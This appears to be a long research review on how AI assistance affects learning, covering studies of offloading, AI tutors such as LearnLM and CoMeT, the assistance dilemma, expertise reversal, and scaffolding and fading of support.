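An experiment that lasts about an hour can't show what happens over years. Some studies of ordinary use cover longer periods, but they are worse than randomised experiments at ruling out other causes.

One of them concerns doctors who already had the skill. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied several centres that had introduced AI to help find them. In examinations done without AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of cases before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. This drop would be more alarming than a shortfall among learners if it meant that experienced doctors had become less observant. But as Trattner points out, a before-and-after comparison does not separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed. The patients might have been different, for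 example.

Trattner also describes a study that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. After they began using AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. Students took up AI at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had started with those who hadn't yet. The comparison is only fair if the two groups' scores would otherwise have changed in similar ways.

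Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for traces of AI use in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics program. They compared word problems, which a student can easily copy into a chatbot, with problems that require the student to read and adjust a graph on screen. Anything that affected all of mathematics, such as a weaker year group, should have affected both kinds of problem.

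After ChatGPT was released in late 2022, the time college students spent on word problems fell steadily relative to graph problems, and by the eleventh quarter it was down 26.9%. It fell by 31.3% in high schools and 9.0% in middle schools, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds. Students were faster in unsupervised tests but not in supervised ones. If they had become more efficient, they should have been faster in both.

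To find out whether the students had learned less, the researchers used a mathematics placement test that many American colleges give. They looked only at questions that the program had assigned at random. In supervised tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 60% of students would otherwise have got a question right, about 53% did, though the true figure could be anywhere from about 46% to just under 60%. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, presumably because students had AI do the test as well.

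This combination of results is hard to explain without AI, but Rismanchian and colleagues never observed anyone using it. The study times and test results also came from different groups of students, so they could not show that the students who had hurried through their word problems were the ones who later failed. Four of the paper's five authors work for the company that owns ALEKS.

If they are right, offloading also makes the user model less accurate. ALEKS estimates what students have mastered from their answers, so a student who pastes in a chatbot's answers will get credit for skills she doesn't have. Her user model will then overestimate her skills rather than lag behind them, and the program will move her on to harder topics.

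### Experiments in which help did no harm

Other experiments found that people learned as much or more with AI. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 university students 25 minutes to study part of an economics textbook for a test. One group had only the text, a second could also question an AI tutor throughout, and a third could use the tutor only after ten minutes. Everyone then took the test without the text or the tutor and earned money for each correct answer.

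The researchers had predicted that students would learn more if they had to read before using AI. Instead, students with unrestricted access scored 0.34 standard deviations above the text-only group, while those who had to wait scored 0.13 above it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 0.21 gap between the two AI groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.066), so the evidence that the delay had no large benefit is stronger than the evidence that it harmed learning.

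Students with unrestricted access read for nearly six minutes on average before asking the tutor anything, and then asked more as they went on. Those who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as they could. Fischer and colleagues think these students had built up questions they could have resolved earlier. A ten-minute wait is a crude way to protect practice, because it applies whether a student is making progress or is stuck on the first page.

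The tutor in this experiment may also have had little practice to replace. The text-only students could not take notes or work through exercises, so they could do little except read and reread. The others could ask the tutor questions, which was probably a more active way to study. In the Turkish school and in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, by contrast, the people without AI were solving the problems that the assistant could have solved for them.

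Help can also come after a pupil's attempt. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi, describes a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. Whenever pupils got the first question in a unit wrong, they received either a written hint or a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a person or LearnLM, an AI model that Google had trained for teaching. A person checked each of LearnLM's messages before the pupil saw it. LearnLM was instructed to ask questions that would lead pupils to find their own mistakes.

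The best measure of learning was the first question of the next unit, which pupils answered before getting any help with it. They got it right 66.2% of the time after a session with LearnLM, 60.7% after one with a human tutor and 56.2% after a written hint. LearnLM's 5.5-point advantage over human tutors was much less certain than its advantage over written hints, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better.

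These results don't contradict the ones from Turkey. Every pupil had some kind of help, so the trial doesn't show whether any of them would have learned more by struggling alone. The pupils had also already tried the problem and made an error, and LearnLM left them to correct it. The human supervisors matter too, because they edited or rewrote about a quarter of LearnLM's messages, most often because it was asking more questions than a pupil would have patience for.

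*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* compares learning with and without help among 274 people working on mathematics problems. Those who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, while those who practised without help improved by 1.85%. People who can't get started on a problem may gain nothing from being left alone with it, and may need help to practise at all.

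According to Trattner, people in an experiment by Karny and colleagues (2024) made a series of decisions in a changing situation and did better while they had AI assistance. Afterwards, the researchers detected no loss of skill and no lasting improvement. A loss may have gone undetected, but the result shows that better performance with assistance isn't always followed by a measurable decline.

### What personalization adds

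In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers varied whether people had help, or what kind, but not whether the assistant knew anything about the person's past. GPT Base and GPT Tutor each followed the same instructions for every student. LearnLM saw the pupil's latest wrong answer but had no record of earlier sessions, and one of the human tutors missed being able to greet a pupil she had already helped twice. The results therefore support the premise that help can displace practice, but provide little evidence on whether a user model makes this better or worse.

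Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *AI Personalization Paradox*. They asked 46 people to read two articles on opposite sides of a debate, such as whether social media is good for society, and then write an essay with suggestions from an AI model. People could highlight passages as they read. The model used only the highlighted passages for half of them, and the full articles for the rest, regardless of what they highlighted. Both groups knew how their version worked.

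People with personalized suggestions highlighted 45% of the text, compared with 5% in the other group, and spent about three minutes longer reading. But they did less of the writing themselves. Unaltered AI text made up 92% of their essays, compared with 71% in the other group, and they made about 590 edits, compared with about 1,850. They also felt less ownership of their essays, rating it 3.7 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.8. Qin and colleagues think people had stopped highlighting to understand the articles and started highlighting to give the AI input.

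So personalization can increase offloading, at least in this setting. The people who got it did more work on the input and less on the essay. However, the AI model had only what they had marked in the past few minutes, which is very different from a year of stored requests. It also could not use anything they hadn't highlighted, so they had a practical reason to highlight almost everything. A version that used the full articles and gave priority to the highlights might have had a different effect. Nobody later wrote an essay without help, so the experiment does not show whether anyone became a worse writer.

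Personalization can also give people more suitable practice. gentic.news' *GPT-4o Tutor Boosts High School Test Scores by 0.15 Standard Deviations* reports a randomised trial in which an AI tutor that personalizes practice problems raised students' final test scores. A system that uses a student's record to choose her next problem still leaves her to solve it, whereas the analyst's assistant uses the analyst's record to decide how to solve the problem for her.

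Her assistant's memory could still matter a good deal, because it affects which kind of help she gets when she doesn't specify. A note that she wants finished queries makes the assistant behave more like GPT Base, while a note that she is learning SQL could make it behave more like GPT Tutor. Students in the Turkish trial did worse in the exam after using GPT Base than after using GPT Tutor, so an outdated note that kept her on the first kind of help for months could plausibly leave her somewhat less skilled. This is an inference, though, because the trial didn't test memory.

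Testing directly whether personalization adds to the loss of practice would take several months. Researchers could give new analysts the same assistant, with its memory switched on for some and off for others, while a third group wrote their queries alone. Partway through, everyone would start a course in SQL, so that the early records no longer matched their goals. Some weeks after the course, they would all write new queries without help. If the analysts whose assistant had a memory did worse than those whose assistant had none, personalization would be adding to the loss. If both groups did equally badly compared with the analysts who had worked alone, the loss would come from the help itself.

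## The assistance dilemma: when to help and when to hold back

The chatbot in the Turkish school did students' practice for them, but in another experiment, people who practised mathematics with ChatGPT's help learned far more than people who practised alone. Both results involve a choice that teachers have always faced. When a pupil is stuck on an equation, a teacher can explain the next step or wait for the pupil to find it.

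In 2007, the psychologists Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven named the choice between giving and withholding help the assistance dilemma. LearnLab, a learning-research centre in Pittsburgh, describes the benefits and drawbacks of each option in *Assistance dilemma*. Students who get less help have to construct knowledge for themselves, but they may flounder, become frustrated and waste time. More help gives them information they would not have produced alone, but they may be less attentive or form no lasting memory of it.

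Koedinger and Aleven proposed dividing help into separate dimensions, such as the timing of feedback or the ratio of worked examples to problems, and finding the best level on each one for a given goal and state of knowledge. They did not expect either side in the decades-long argument between direct instruction and discovery to turn out right in general.

To do that, researchers have to measure how much help a student is getting. LearnLab's *Assistance* gives two ways. One is to measure how likely students are to perform well during practice, since more help should make success more likely. The other is to compare how much information students are given. A worked example gives more assistance than the matching problem because it contains everything in the problem plus the steps and the answer.

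These measures can give different results, and neither one measures learning. In the Turkish trial, GPT Tutor gave more assistance than GPT Base by the first measure, because students solved more practice problems with it, but arguably less by the second, because it withheld answers.

### Experiments with Cognitive Tutors

Koedinger and Aleven drew on years of experiments with Cognitive Tutors. The experiments compared versions of the same tutor that differed in what they told students and what they made students do.

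Some studies varied the timing of feedback. A tutor for the programming language LISP pointed out each error as soon as a student made it. This helped even strong university students finish their exercises faster. But a student who has to fix an error at once never sees what it would have led to. With a later tutor for spreadsheet formulas, students learned more when the program gave them a chance to notice and correct errors themselves.

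Other studies varied the content of the messages. Students working on geometry proofs corrected their errors more successfully when the tutor told them what they should be trying to achieve than when it only marked a step as wrong.

In another set of experiments, some students using a geometry tutor had to justify each step by naming the rule they had used, while others only had to solve the problems. The students who explained their steps understood the material better and did better on unfamiliar problems. Explaining takes time, so students who do it get through fewer problems in a lesson.

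The researchers also tested the tutors' method of choosing problems. Students who kept getting problems on their weak skills until the tutor judged those skills mastered did better on later tests than students who worked through the same fixed set of problems. The first group also spent longer practising, so part of the benefit may have come from the extra work.

Students benefited both from being told what to aim for and from having to produce their own explanations, so these results don't favour either giving or withholding help overall. Koedinger and Aleven concluded that the field still had no way to predict the right balance in a new case.

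### A formula for the trade-off

In 2008 Koedinger and Aleven, with Philip Pavlik and Bruce McLaren, proposed a formula for making such predictions. Pavlik and Koedinger, in *Generalizing the Assistance Formula across multiple dimensions of instructional assistance*, give its general form:

L = [P × Sb + (1 − P) × Fb] / [P × Sc + (1 − P) × Fc]

P is the probability that the learner succeeds at a piece of practice. Sb and Fb are the benefits of success and failure, meaning how much she learns from each, and Sc and Fc are their costs, for example in minutes. The top line is how much she learns from an attempt on average, and the bottom line is the average cost of an attempt. If costs are measured in minutes, L is her learning per minute.

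Help raises P but usually lowers Sb, because someone learns less from a success if the helper did most of the work. When the analyst pastes in a finished query without reading it, P is close to 1 but Sb is close to 0, so L is close to 0 too. When she faced an empty screen on her first day, P was close to 0 and she would have spent nearly all her time failing. The best level of help is somewhere in between, so a graph of learning against help is shaped like an upside-down U.

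Some invented numbers show how the best level changes as she improves. Suppose she practises writing queries either with a worked example of a similar query beside her or without one:

| Type of practice | If she succeeds | If she fails |
|---|---|---|
| With an example | Learns 4 units in 4 minutes | Learns 1 unit in 8 minutes |
| Without an example | Learns 10 units in 5 minutes | Learns 2 units in 15 minutes |

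As a beginner she succeeds 80% of the time with an example and 10% without. After some months, these figures are 95% and 80%. The formula then gives:

| Stage | Type of practice | Learning per attempt | Minutes per attempt | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | With an example | 3.4 | 4.8 | 0.71 |
| Beginner | Without an example | 2.8 | 14.0 | 0.20 |
| Some months later | With an example | 3.85 | 4.2 | 0.92 |
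| Some months later | Without an example | 8.4 | 7.0 | 1.20 |

The beginner learns about three and a half times as fast with the examples, mostly because they save her time; she learns only slightly more from each attempt. Some months later, she learns about 30% faster without them, because she can now usually succeed alone and learns more when she does.

The answer also depends on what happens when she fails. Suppose the database's error messages were so clear that a failed attempt without an example took her 5 minutes instead of 15, and she learned 4 units from it instead of 2. Without examples, L would then be 0.92 for the beginner, and she should do without them from the start. A designer who wants to give less help might therefore begin by making errors quicker to recover from and easier to learn from.

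The formula has four benefits and costs, and someone who chose their values after seeing a result could make it fit almost any result. It makes a real prediction only if researchers have measured the values in advance. Pavlik and Koedinger report that researchers had done this for the interval between practice trials. Someone who reviews a foreign word after a minute will almost certainly remember it but gain little, whereas after a month she would gain more from remembering it but may well have forgotten it. Researchers had also made some progress on the ratios of examples to problems and of study to testing. It was still a hypothesis that the formula would work for many other kinds of help.

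The benefits of help are difficult to measure even with plenty of data. *Does help help?* (Beck, Chang and colleagues, 2008) used three methods to evaluate a tutoring program's help. Two of them, including one that constructed experimental trials from existing records, indicated that help hurt students. The third estimated each student's knowledge at the same time as the effect of the help, and indicated that help improved both the current attempt and long-term learning. Beck and colleagues consider the third method the strongest. This is plausible because students tend to get help with things they don't know, and a method that doesn't fully allow for this will make the help look worse than it is. Still, it is uncomfortable that the choice of method determines whether help appears to benefit students or hurt them.

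The best assistance also depends on which benefit a tutor is designed to maximise. Schmucker (2025) trained programs to choose among different kinds of assistance, such as hints and definitions of key words in a question. No kind was best in every case, and the assistance that most helped students when they retried a question was not always best for their performance on later questions. A tutor that selected hints only by their effect on the retry could therefore keep choosing ones that were less useful for later questions. For each question, Schmucker's method selects which of these outcomes the program is trained to improve.

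### When help starts to get in the way

Slava Kalyuga and other researchers have studied the reversal in the analyst's numbers since the 1990s under the name "expertise reversal effect". A teaching method that works better than another for beginners can work worse for people who know more. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* describes an experiment with extracts from Shakespeare's plays. Novices learned more when each line came with a modern translation and an explanation, while Shakespeare experts learned more from the original text alone.

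The newest meta-analysis, by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier and colleagues (2025), combined 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* reports that students with little prior knowledge learned more with high support than with low support, by 0.505 standard deviations. Students with a lot of prior knowledge learned more with low support, by 0.428 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average novice with high support would outscore about 69% of novices with low support, and the average advanced student with low support would outscore about 67% of advanced students with high support.

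One explanation is that working memory, which holds a person's current thoughts, has little room. A beginner needs someone to organise the material so that she can concentrate on the essentials. An advanced student already has much of it in long-term memory, so a detailed explanation gives her more to read and reconcile with what she knows, without adding information. Learning & the Brain also describes an explanation based on motivation, in which support makes novices feel competent but makes experts feel less free. If the problem is extra reading, an explanation that experts can ignore should do little harm, but if it is a loss of freedom, how the tutor offers help may matter as much as what the help contains.

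In the analyst's invented numbers, though, her learning with examples kept rising, and she just learned faster without them. The formula can produce a reversal even if support never interferes with anyone's thinking. The meta-analysis is stronger evidence for the reversal than for any one explanation of it.

The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities, and few studies covered primary schools. Many individual experiments show a clear difference only for novices or only for experts. In *Exploring the assistance dilemma*, McLaren, van Gog and colleagues (2014) compared four kinds of instructional material and found no sign that the best kind depended on prior knowledge. Worked examples were the most efficient in students' time and mental effort. The result surprised the researchers, who proposed a follow-up study.

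The averages in the meta-analysis also come from comparing people who knew different amounts. They suggest that a student will need less support as she learns, but they don't show when a tutor should reduce it. Prior knowledge and support both vary by degrees, and "high" support in one study might count as low in another.

### The right rule with an outdated estimate

Using the analyst's numbers, a tutor that knew when to withdraw help would compare the two values of L and stop showing her examples once she would learn faster without them. This happens when her chance of success alone is around 60% to 70%. The rule is correct, but the tutor has to apply it to an estimate of what she can do.

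If her success rate without examples rises by two percentage points a week, and the tutor tracks it using the moving average described earlier with λ at 0.1, the tutor's estimate ends up 20 points too low, so it stops showing examples ten weeks late. When she can write 80% of queries alone, the tutor still estimates 60% and keeps showing examples. She then learns 0.92 units a minute instead of 1.20, about a quarter less.

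A tutor can also make the opposite mistake and overestimate a student. If she has pasted a chatbot's answers into her homework, she may look as if she could solve 80% of problems alone when she can solve only 10%. If the tutor then takes away the examples, she learns 0.20 units a minute instead of 0.71, a loss of nearly three quarters. With these numbers, withdrawing help too early is much worse than withdrawing it too late. The meta-analysis found differences of similar size for novices and advanced students, so this isn't a general rule, but the example is a reason to consider the two mistakes separately when choosing how cautious a tutor should be.

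The tutor in this scenario could also observe how well the analyst does alone, which is unrealistic. If it shows her an example every time, it sees only her success rate with examples, which rises from 80% to 95%, while her success rate alone rises from 10% to 80%. The help improves her results but hides most of her progress from the tutor. Updating the estimate faster would therefore solve the problem only if the tutor also got evidence of what she can do alone.

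### Letting learners choose

A learner may know that she has just understood something, or that she is too tired to struggle with a problem tonight, long before a program could infer it. Perhaps the tutor could simply let her ask for help, and wouldn't need a good estimate of her state. Cognitive Tutors already offer hints on request. The hints usually begin with general advice and become more specific, and the last one, called the bottom-out hint, more or less gives the answer.

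Roll, Aleven and colleagues report in *Towards Tutoring Metacognition* that students often use these hints badly. In one set of records, 30% of students' actions were "clicking through hints", which means requesting hints too quickly to read them properly. Other students avoid help they need. They may guess instead, or believe that making an error is better than asking for a hint, or that only weak people ask. In other research on these tutors, students often didn't ask for a hint even after several errors.

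Clicking through to the answer may help a beginner who then studies it as a worked example. The records show how long she spent on each hint but not what she was thinking. Estimates of how often students misuse help also depend heavily on the definition of misuse. One analysis classed 72% of actions as unproductive, whereas the program that Roll and colleagues tested classed 17% as errors.

That program, the Help Tutor, was designed to teach students to use hints better. It ran alongside a geometry tutor and compared each student's actions with a model of good help-seeking. When a student clicked through hints too quickly, for example, it displayed a message recommending a better action. It left the decision to her, because the researchers wanted students to learn to make it well on their own.

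Two classroom studies, with 60 and 84 students, compared students using the Help Tutor with a control group using the ordinary geometry tutor. The second study added a lesson on when to ask for help and exercises in which students assessed their own skills. These exercises took up about 10% of the students' time.

The students made fewer help-seeking errors, asked for fewer bottom-out hints and spent longer reading the hints they got. In the month after the second study, when they had gone back to the ordinary tutor, they still read a hint for an average of 12 seconds before asking for the next one, compared with 8 seconds in the control group. In that study they also gave better answers to written questions about what to do in situations such as getting an unexpected error message. But they used the optional hints on a paper test no better than the control group did.

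They also learned no more geometry. Roll and colleagues describe the test scores across three units as a virtual tie. This was surprising because students who made more help-seeking errors in the first study had learned less (a correlation of −0.42). If errors were the cause, they would account for about 18% of the variation in how much students learned.

Roll and colleagues suggest that students who don't care about geometry both click through hints and learn little, so teaching them to click more slowly treats only a symptom. Students may also have spent longer reading the hints without thinking harder about them. The Help Tutor checked how long they took but not how they understood the explanation. Roll and colleagues point to other experiments in which the content of the help mattered. In one, hints that explained a principle worked better than hints about what to do next.

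Students often choose badly, but the Help Tutor results give little reason to think that correcting their choices would be enough to make them learn more. The research also didn't test overruling students, for instance by locking the bottom-out hint until they had tried the problem. The closest evidence from the AI experiments is Fischer and colleagues' ten-minute delay, which did not help, though those students were reading a textbook rather than solving problems.

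Giving learners control works better for some than for others. Some students click through hints to avoid the work, while others never ask for help and may need the tutor to offer it. Unrequested hints have helped some students and saved them time, but the tutor has to predict who will get stuck, so it again depends on its estimate of the student.

Unlike a reluctant geometry student, the analyst has decided to learn. She probably knows better than her assistant whether she could write a particular query and whether she has time to try. On a quiet Tuesday, she might ask for a hint and make good use of it. But on a Friday afternoon, she has the same motive for going straight to the answer as a student who wants to finish her homework, though hers is easier to justify.

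### Familiar subjects as a form of help

Tutors can also personalize the subject matter of a problem, for example by teaching percentages through football to one pupil and through cooking to another. Researchers have mostly regarded this as a way to motivate people. Walkington and Maull (2011), in *Exploring the Assistance Dilemma*, argue that it could also be a form of assistance, because it may help people learn new concepts. They carried out two studies to explore the idea.

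The analyst's case illustrates their argument. A textbook exercise might use the records of an imaginary airline, while one made for her could use her own company's tables. She already knows that one customer can place several orders, so she will notice if a query counts twice as many customers as the company has. In the airline exercise, she would have to work out how passengers, bookings and flights are related before she could spot the same error. Her company's tables make success more likely, so they are assistance by LearnLab's first measure, even though the extra information comes from her and the exercise itself may contain no more than the textbook's.

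If familiar subjects are a form of help, they have drawbacks as well as benefits. They let a beginner concentrate on the new skill, but someone who practises only on them may not learn to make sense of unfamiliar data, which she would have to do in her first week at another company. Her tutor could also overestimate her ability, because all its evidence would come from tables she knew. If football problems help a football fan as well as motivate her, the tutor should sometimes give her a problem about something else, even while she still loves football. A designer who thinks of football problems only as motivation would have no reason to include that change of subject.

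## Scaffolding and fading: how support is meant to shrink

With the invented numbers above, the analyst should practise with worked examples at first and later do without them. Scaffolding is temporary support that lets a learner do what she can't yet do alone. The term comes from *The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976). The paper was descriptive, as Hendrick points out in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, so it did not test whether scaffolding works better than other kinds of help.

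Wood's *The Why? What? When? and How? of Tutoring*, a talk from 2002, gives a good example of fading support. Two six-year-olds were checking whether they had enough money for an 18-pence eraser. The boy counted a ten-pence coin as one and decided they didn't. The girl picked up the coin, said it was ten, and counted on from there through the pennies. When the boy's turn came, she let him count, and he started from ten. The next day he could do a variety of similar tasks on his own. The researchers had chosen children who were about to discover this idea, so learning it usually takes longer.

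*Scaffolding in teacher-student interaction* (2010), a review by Janneke van de Pol and two colleagues, identifies three key characteristics of scaffolding: contingency, fading and transfer of responsibility. Contingency means adjusting support to what the learner has just shown, as the girl did when she responded to the boy's mistake. Fading means reducing the support, as she did when she let him count. Responsibility had transferred to him by the next day, when he managed without her.

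The analyst's finished queries are a form of help, but they have none of these characteristics. She gets a complete query however much she knows, the amount of help never falls, and the assistant remains responsible for the writing. Not everyone defines scaffolding so strictly, though, and *Scaffolding: Definition, Current Debates, and Future Directions* lists whether it requires continual assessment and fading among the questions researchers still dispute.

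### The contingent shift rule

Wood and his colleagues turned contingency into a rule, now known as the contingent shift rule. After the learner fails, the tutor gives more help, and after she succeeds, the tutor gives less. Wood distinguishes five levels of help, which might look like this for the analyst:

| Level | What the tutor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Makes a general comment | "I'm not sure about that total." |
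| 2 | Names something to do or check | "Check how often each customer appears." |
| 3 | Also points to the right place | Highlights the line that combines the two tables |
| 4 | Offers a choice of next steps | "Should you match on customer number or order number?" |
| 5 | Demonstrates the next step | Writes the line |

If a level 2 hint doesn't help the learner, the tutor immediately moves to level 3. If she then succeeds, the tutor tries level 1 or 2 the next time she has the same difficulty. Wood describes each move as a hypothesis about how much help she needs.

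The rule depends only on how she responded to the last piece of help, so it avoids the lag of an estimate of her skill averaged over weeks. A lucky guess can mislead it more easily, but the mistake does little harm because the tutor gives more help again as soon as she fails. As described earlier, a tutor that always shows an example never finds out what a student can do without one. A contingent tutor reduces this problem by repeatedly offering less help and checking whether she can manage with it.

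Wood says the rule sounds easy but is hard to follow. A tutor has to remember how much help worked last time and resist doing the task for the learner. Tutors often repeat what they have already said and add more detail, which makes the message harder to understand. They also have to decide when to step in, and Wood found no general answer to how long a learner should struggle first.

The commercial tutoring programs he and Heather Wood found all stepped in after a fixed time or number of attempts, and their help was almost never contingent. The two researchers' own programs gave contingent help, but only when the learner asked for it. This has the same weakness as the hints in Cognitive Tutors, because children who know less tend to ask for help less often when they are in trouble.

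Wood also accepts that highly contingent tutoring is rare in everyday life and that some children learn very well without it. He thinks it matters most for people who are struggling.

### Contingent teaching in classrooms

A teacher with a whole class to help has even less chance to follow the rule. *Teacher Scaffolding in Small-Group Work* (van de Pol, Volman and colleagues) reports that scaffolding is rare in classrooms. *The effects of scaffolding in the classroom* (van de Pol, Volman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether more of it would help, in a study of 30 Dutch teachers and 768 students aged 12 to 15. All the classes did a five-lesson project on the European Union in small groups. Seventeen of the teachers were also trained in scaffolding, partly by watching videos of their own lessons with a researcher.

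The researchers measured contingency in three-turn exchanges in which a teacher spoke, a student replied and the teacher spoke again. In one example, a teacher asked what "internal market" meant, and a student said it had to do with the market on Sunday. The teacher then asked whether the student could relate it to the European Union and trade. This counted as contingent because the teacher gave more guidance after a poor answer, whereas telling the student to carry on would not have counted.

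The share of contingent sequences rose from 43% to 87% among the trained teachers and hardly changed among the others. But the training also made help less frequent. In the trained teachers' classes, the time groups worked alone between visits rose from about five minutes to more than nine.

Van de Pol and colleagues found that more contingent teaching did not raise students' scores overall on either a multiple-choice test or a written assignment. After they adjusted for how much effort students said they had made, multiple-choice scores rose with highly contingent support when groups worked alone for long periods, but with less contingent support when the teacher came often. The written assignment did not show this pattern.

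This is weak evidence that contingent support works only when help is infrequent. Contingency and the time students spent without the teacher had both changed, so the researchers analysed these two measurements instead of comparing trained and untrained teachers. Other differences between the classes could therefore have affected the results. Adjusting for effort is also questionable, because good support might work partly by making students try harder. The contingency scores came from only two short conversations per teacher before the training and two after it.

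The pattern is still plausible. A teacher who comes back every few minutes to check what students understand may interrupt them more than one who answers a question and leaves. AI tutors can respond to every line a student writes, so if the same is true of them, they may need to stay silent for longer as well as choose the right level of help.

### Fading worked examples

A tutor can also plan in advance how to reduce help. In *From Example Study to Problem Solving*, Renkl, Atkinson and Maier proposed starting with a complete worked example, then leaving out more and more of the solution until learners solve whole problems alone. In one version, called backward fading, the last step goes first. For the analyst, five exercises might go like this, each with a different query:

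| Exercise | Choose the tables | Match their records | Select the dates | Add up the totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shown | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| 2 | Shown | Shown | Shown | She writes it |
| 3 | Shown | Shown | She writes it | She writes it |
| 4 | Shown | She writes it | She writes it | She writes it |
| 5 | She writes it | She writes it | She writes it | She writes it |

Given the expertise reversal effect, learners should eventually move on from worked examples. Renkl and Atkinson, in *Structuring the Transition From Example Study to Problem Solving*, explain why the change can be gradual. As learners improve, the material takes up less of their working memory, which leaves more room for solving problems.

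Fading reliably improves performance on new problems similar to those in the lesson, compared with the usual alternative of giving learners a complete example followed by a complete problem (Atkinson, Renkl and Merrill, 2003). It does not reliably help with less similar problems. In two experiments, Atkinson and colleagues therefore combined fading with prompts to identify the principle behind each worked step, which produced medium to large benefits on both kinds of problem. It seems that someone can learn to fill in a missing step without understanding why it is there, so reducing help may not be enough alone.

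The schedule in the table is the same for everyone, which means assuming they all learn at the same speed. *Learner Achievement and Attitudes under Different Paces of Transitioning* compared a slow transition to independent problem solving with a fast one and an immediate one. Learners with little prior knowledge did best with the slow transition. The pace made no significant difference for those with a medium amount.

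Adaptive fading withdraws support according to evidence about the individual learner rather than on a schedule. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier examples, by Reisslein and colleagues (2006) and Salden and colleagues (2010). A worked step comes back if the learner's record of correct answers, or the tutor's estimate of her mastery, gets worse. Cognitive Tutors are well suited to this because they already keep such estimates up to date. Another reason to add worked examples to these tutors, according to LearnLab's *Does learning from worked-out examples improve tutored problem solving?*, is that problem solving by itself does not focus students enough on the underlying principles.

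A tutor with a separate estimate of the analyst's skill at each step could let her choose the tables while still showing her how to match their records. An estimate based on many answers is less affected by a lucky guess than the contingent shift rule is, but it can lag behind her current skill.

### Why fading made little difference across studies

If fading helps students learn, they should learn more from programs that reduce their support than from programs that don't. Brian Belland and colleagues looked for this difference in a series of meta-analyses of computer-based scaffolding in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

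Early results suggested that how support faded mattered. *A Preliminary Meta-analysis On the Influence of Scaffolding Characteristics* (Belland, Walker and colleagues, 2014) covered 35 studies and found larger effects when support changed with the learner's performance than when it faded on a fixed schedule. *A Pilot Meta-Analysis of Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education* (Belland, Walker and colleagues, 2015) reported that differences in fading explained 30% of the variability in outcomes, and that programs with no fading had larger effects than programs with fixed fading.

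The full meta-analysis, *Synthesizing Results From Empirical Research on Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education* (2017), did not confirm these differences. It combined 333 outcomes from 144 experimental studies and found an average benefit of 0.46 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student with scaffolding would outscore about 68% of students without it. The benefit did not depend on whether the support changed over time, or on what the program based the changes on.

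The simplest explanation is that the early differences were due to chance. Belland and colleagues had compared several features of scaffolding in a small set of studies, so one or two features could easily have looked important by accident.

Another possibility is that few of the programs faded support in response to evidence of learning. Hou and colleagues say that software described as scaffolding has often lost the defining properties of scaffolding. A program that removes its hints after the third problem, whatever the student has done, will remove them too early for some students and too late for others. However, the full meta-analysis compared different reasons for changing support and found no advantage for any of them. A lack of adaptive programs can explain that result only if there were too few for a reliable comparison.

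Comparisons between studies are also less reliable than experiments, because programs with fading may have differed from the others in subject, length or students' age. These differences could have hidden a benefit of fading.

The kind of task probably matters too. The meta-analysis covered courses on open-ended problems, where a program might help students plan an investigation or organise their evidence. Students may not outgrow this help within a single course, so continuing it would do them no harm. But a student who repeats the same few steps in every exercise could outgrow a worked example in an afternoon. The meta-analysis therefore doesn't contradict the benefits of fading worked examples, but it is evidence against the idea that all scaffolding must fade to be effective.

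### CoMeT: adjusting help within a conversation

Hou and colleagues' AI tutor, CoMeT, is meant to follow the contingent shift rule in conversation. It separates how much work the tutor does from how much the learner has to decide. It may write a whole program for the learner, but it should first ask her about the decisions the program depends on.

One of their tasks was to write a program that calculates bus fares, with a surcharge for travel "before 9am". The learner has to decide whether this includes a journey at exactly 9:00. CoMeT keeps a list of such decisions and helps with one of them at a time, using up to three prompts:

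1. It names the decision and points to the words in the task that settle it.
2. It asks again with a more specific hint.
3. It works through a similar case and asks the learner to apply the reasoning to her own. For example, if a shop delivers free on orders above $50, an order of exactly $50 still pays for delivery.

If she still hasn't used the help, CoMeT concedes. It makes that decision for her, explains its choice and continues with the program. (The paper's main text describes three prompts, but the instructions printed for this ladder in its appendix concede after two.)

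The rule for moving between levels is:

next level = 1, if the learner used the last help

next level = current level + 1, if she did not

Wood would reduce help by a level or two after a success, whereas CoMeT goes straight back to its lightest prompt. Simple questions that CoMeT can answer directly don't change the level of help. CoMeT counts requests for help and requests to write the program together, so a learner can't return to the first prompt by switching from one kind of request to the other.

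Hou and colleagues compared CoMeT with two other tutors that used the same language model. One was an unrestricted assistant that answered questions and wrote programs whenever people asked. The other only asked questions, unless someone said they were giving up or made no progress for a set number of rounds, in which case it helped with content. CoMeT also helped with content in those two cases.

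Of the 162 adults who began the study, 131 completed all three programming tasks, each with a different tutor. The researchers varied the order of the tutors.

| Measure | CoMeT | Unrestricted assistant | Question-only tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| How hard people had to think (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 2.98 | 3.34 |
| Frustration (1 to 5) | 2.44 | 2.02 | 2.73 |
| Sessions in which people asked the tutor to write something | 50.4% | 51.1% | 23.7% |
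| Sessions in which the tutor's work went into their workspace | 48.1% | 23.7% | 9.2% |
| Complete programs the tutor wrote in the chat, per session | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| Failed program runs per session | 4.06 | 2.37 | 5.44 |
| Sessions in which the tutor gave up the full answer | 6.1% | 59.5% | 16.0% |

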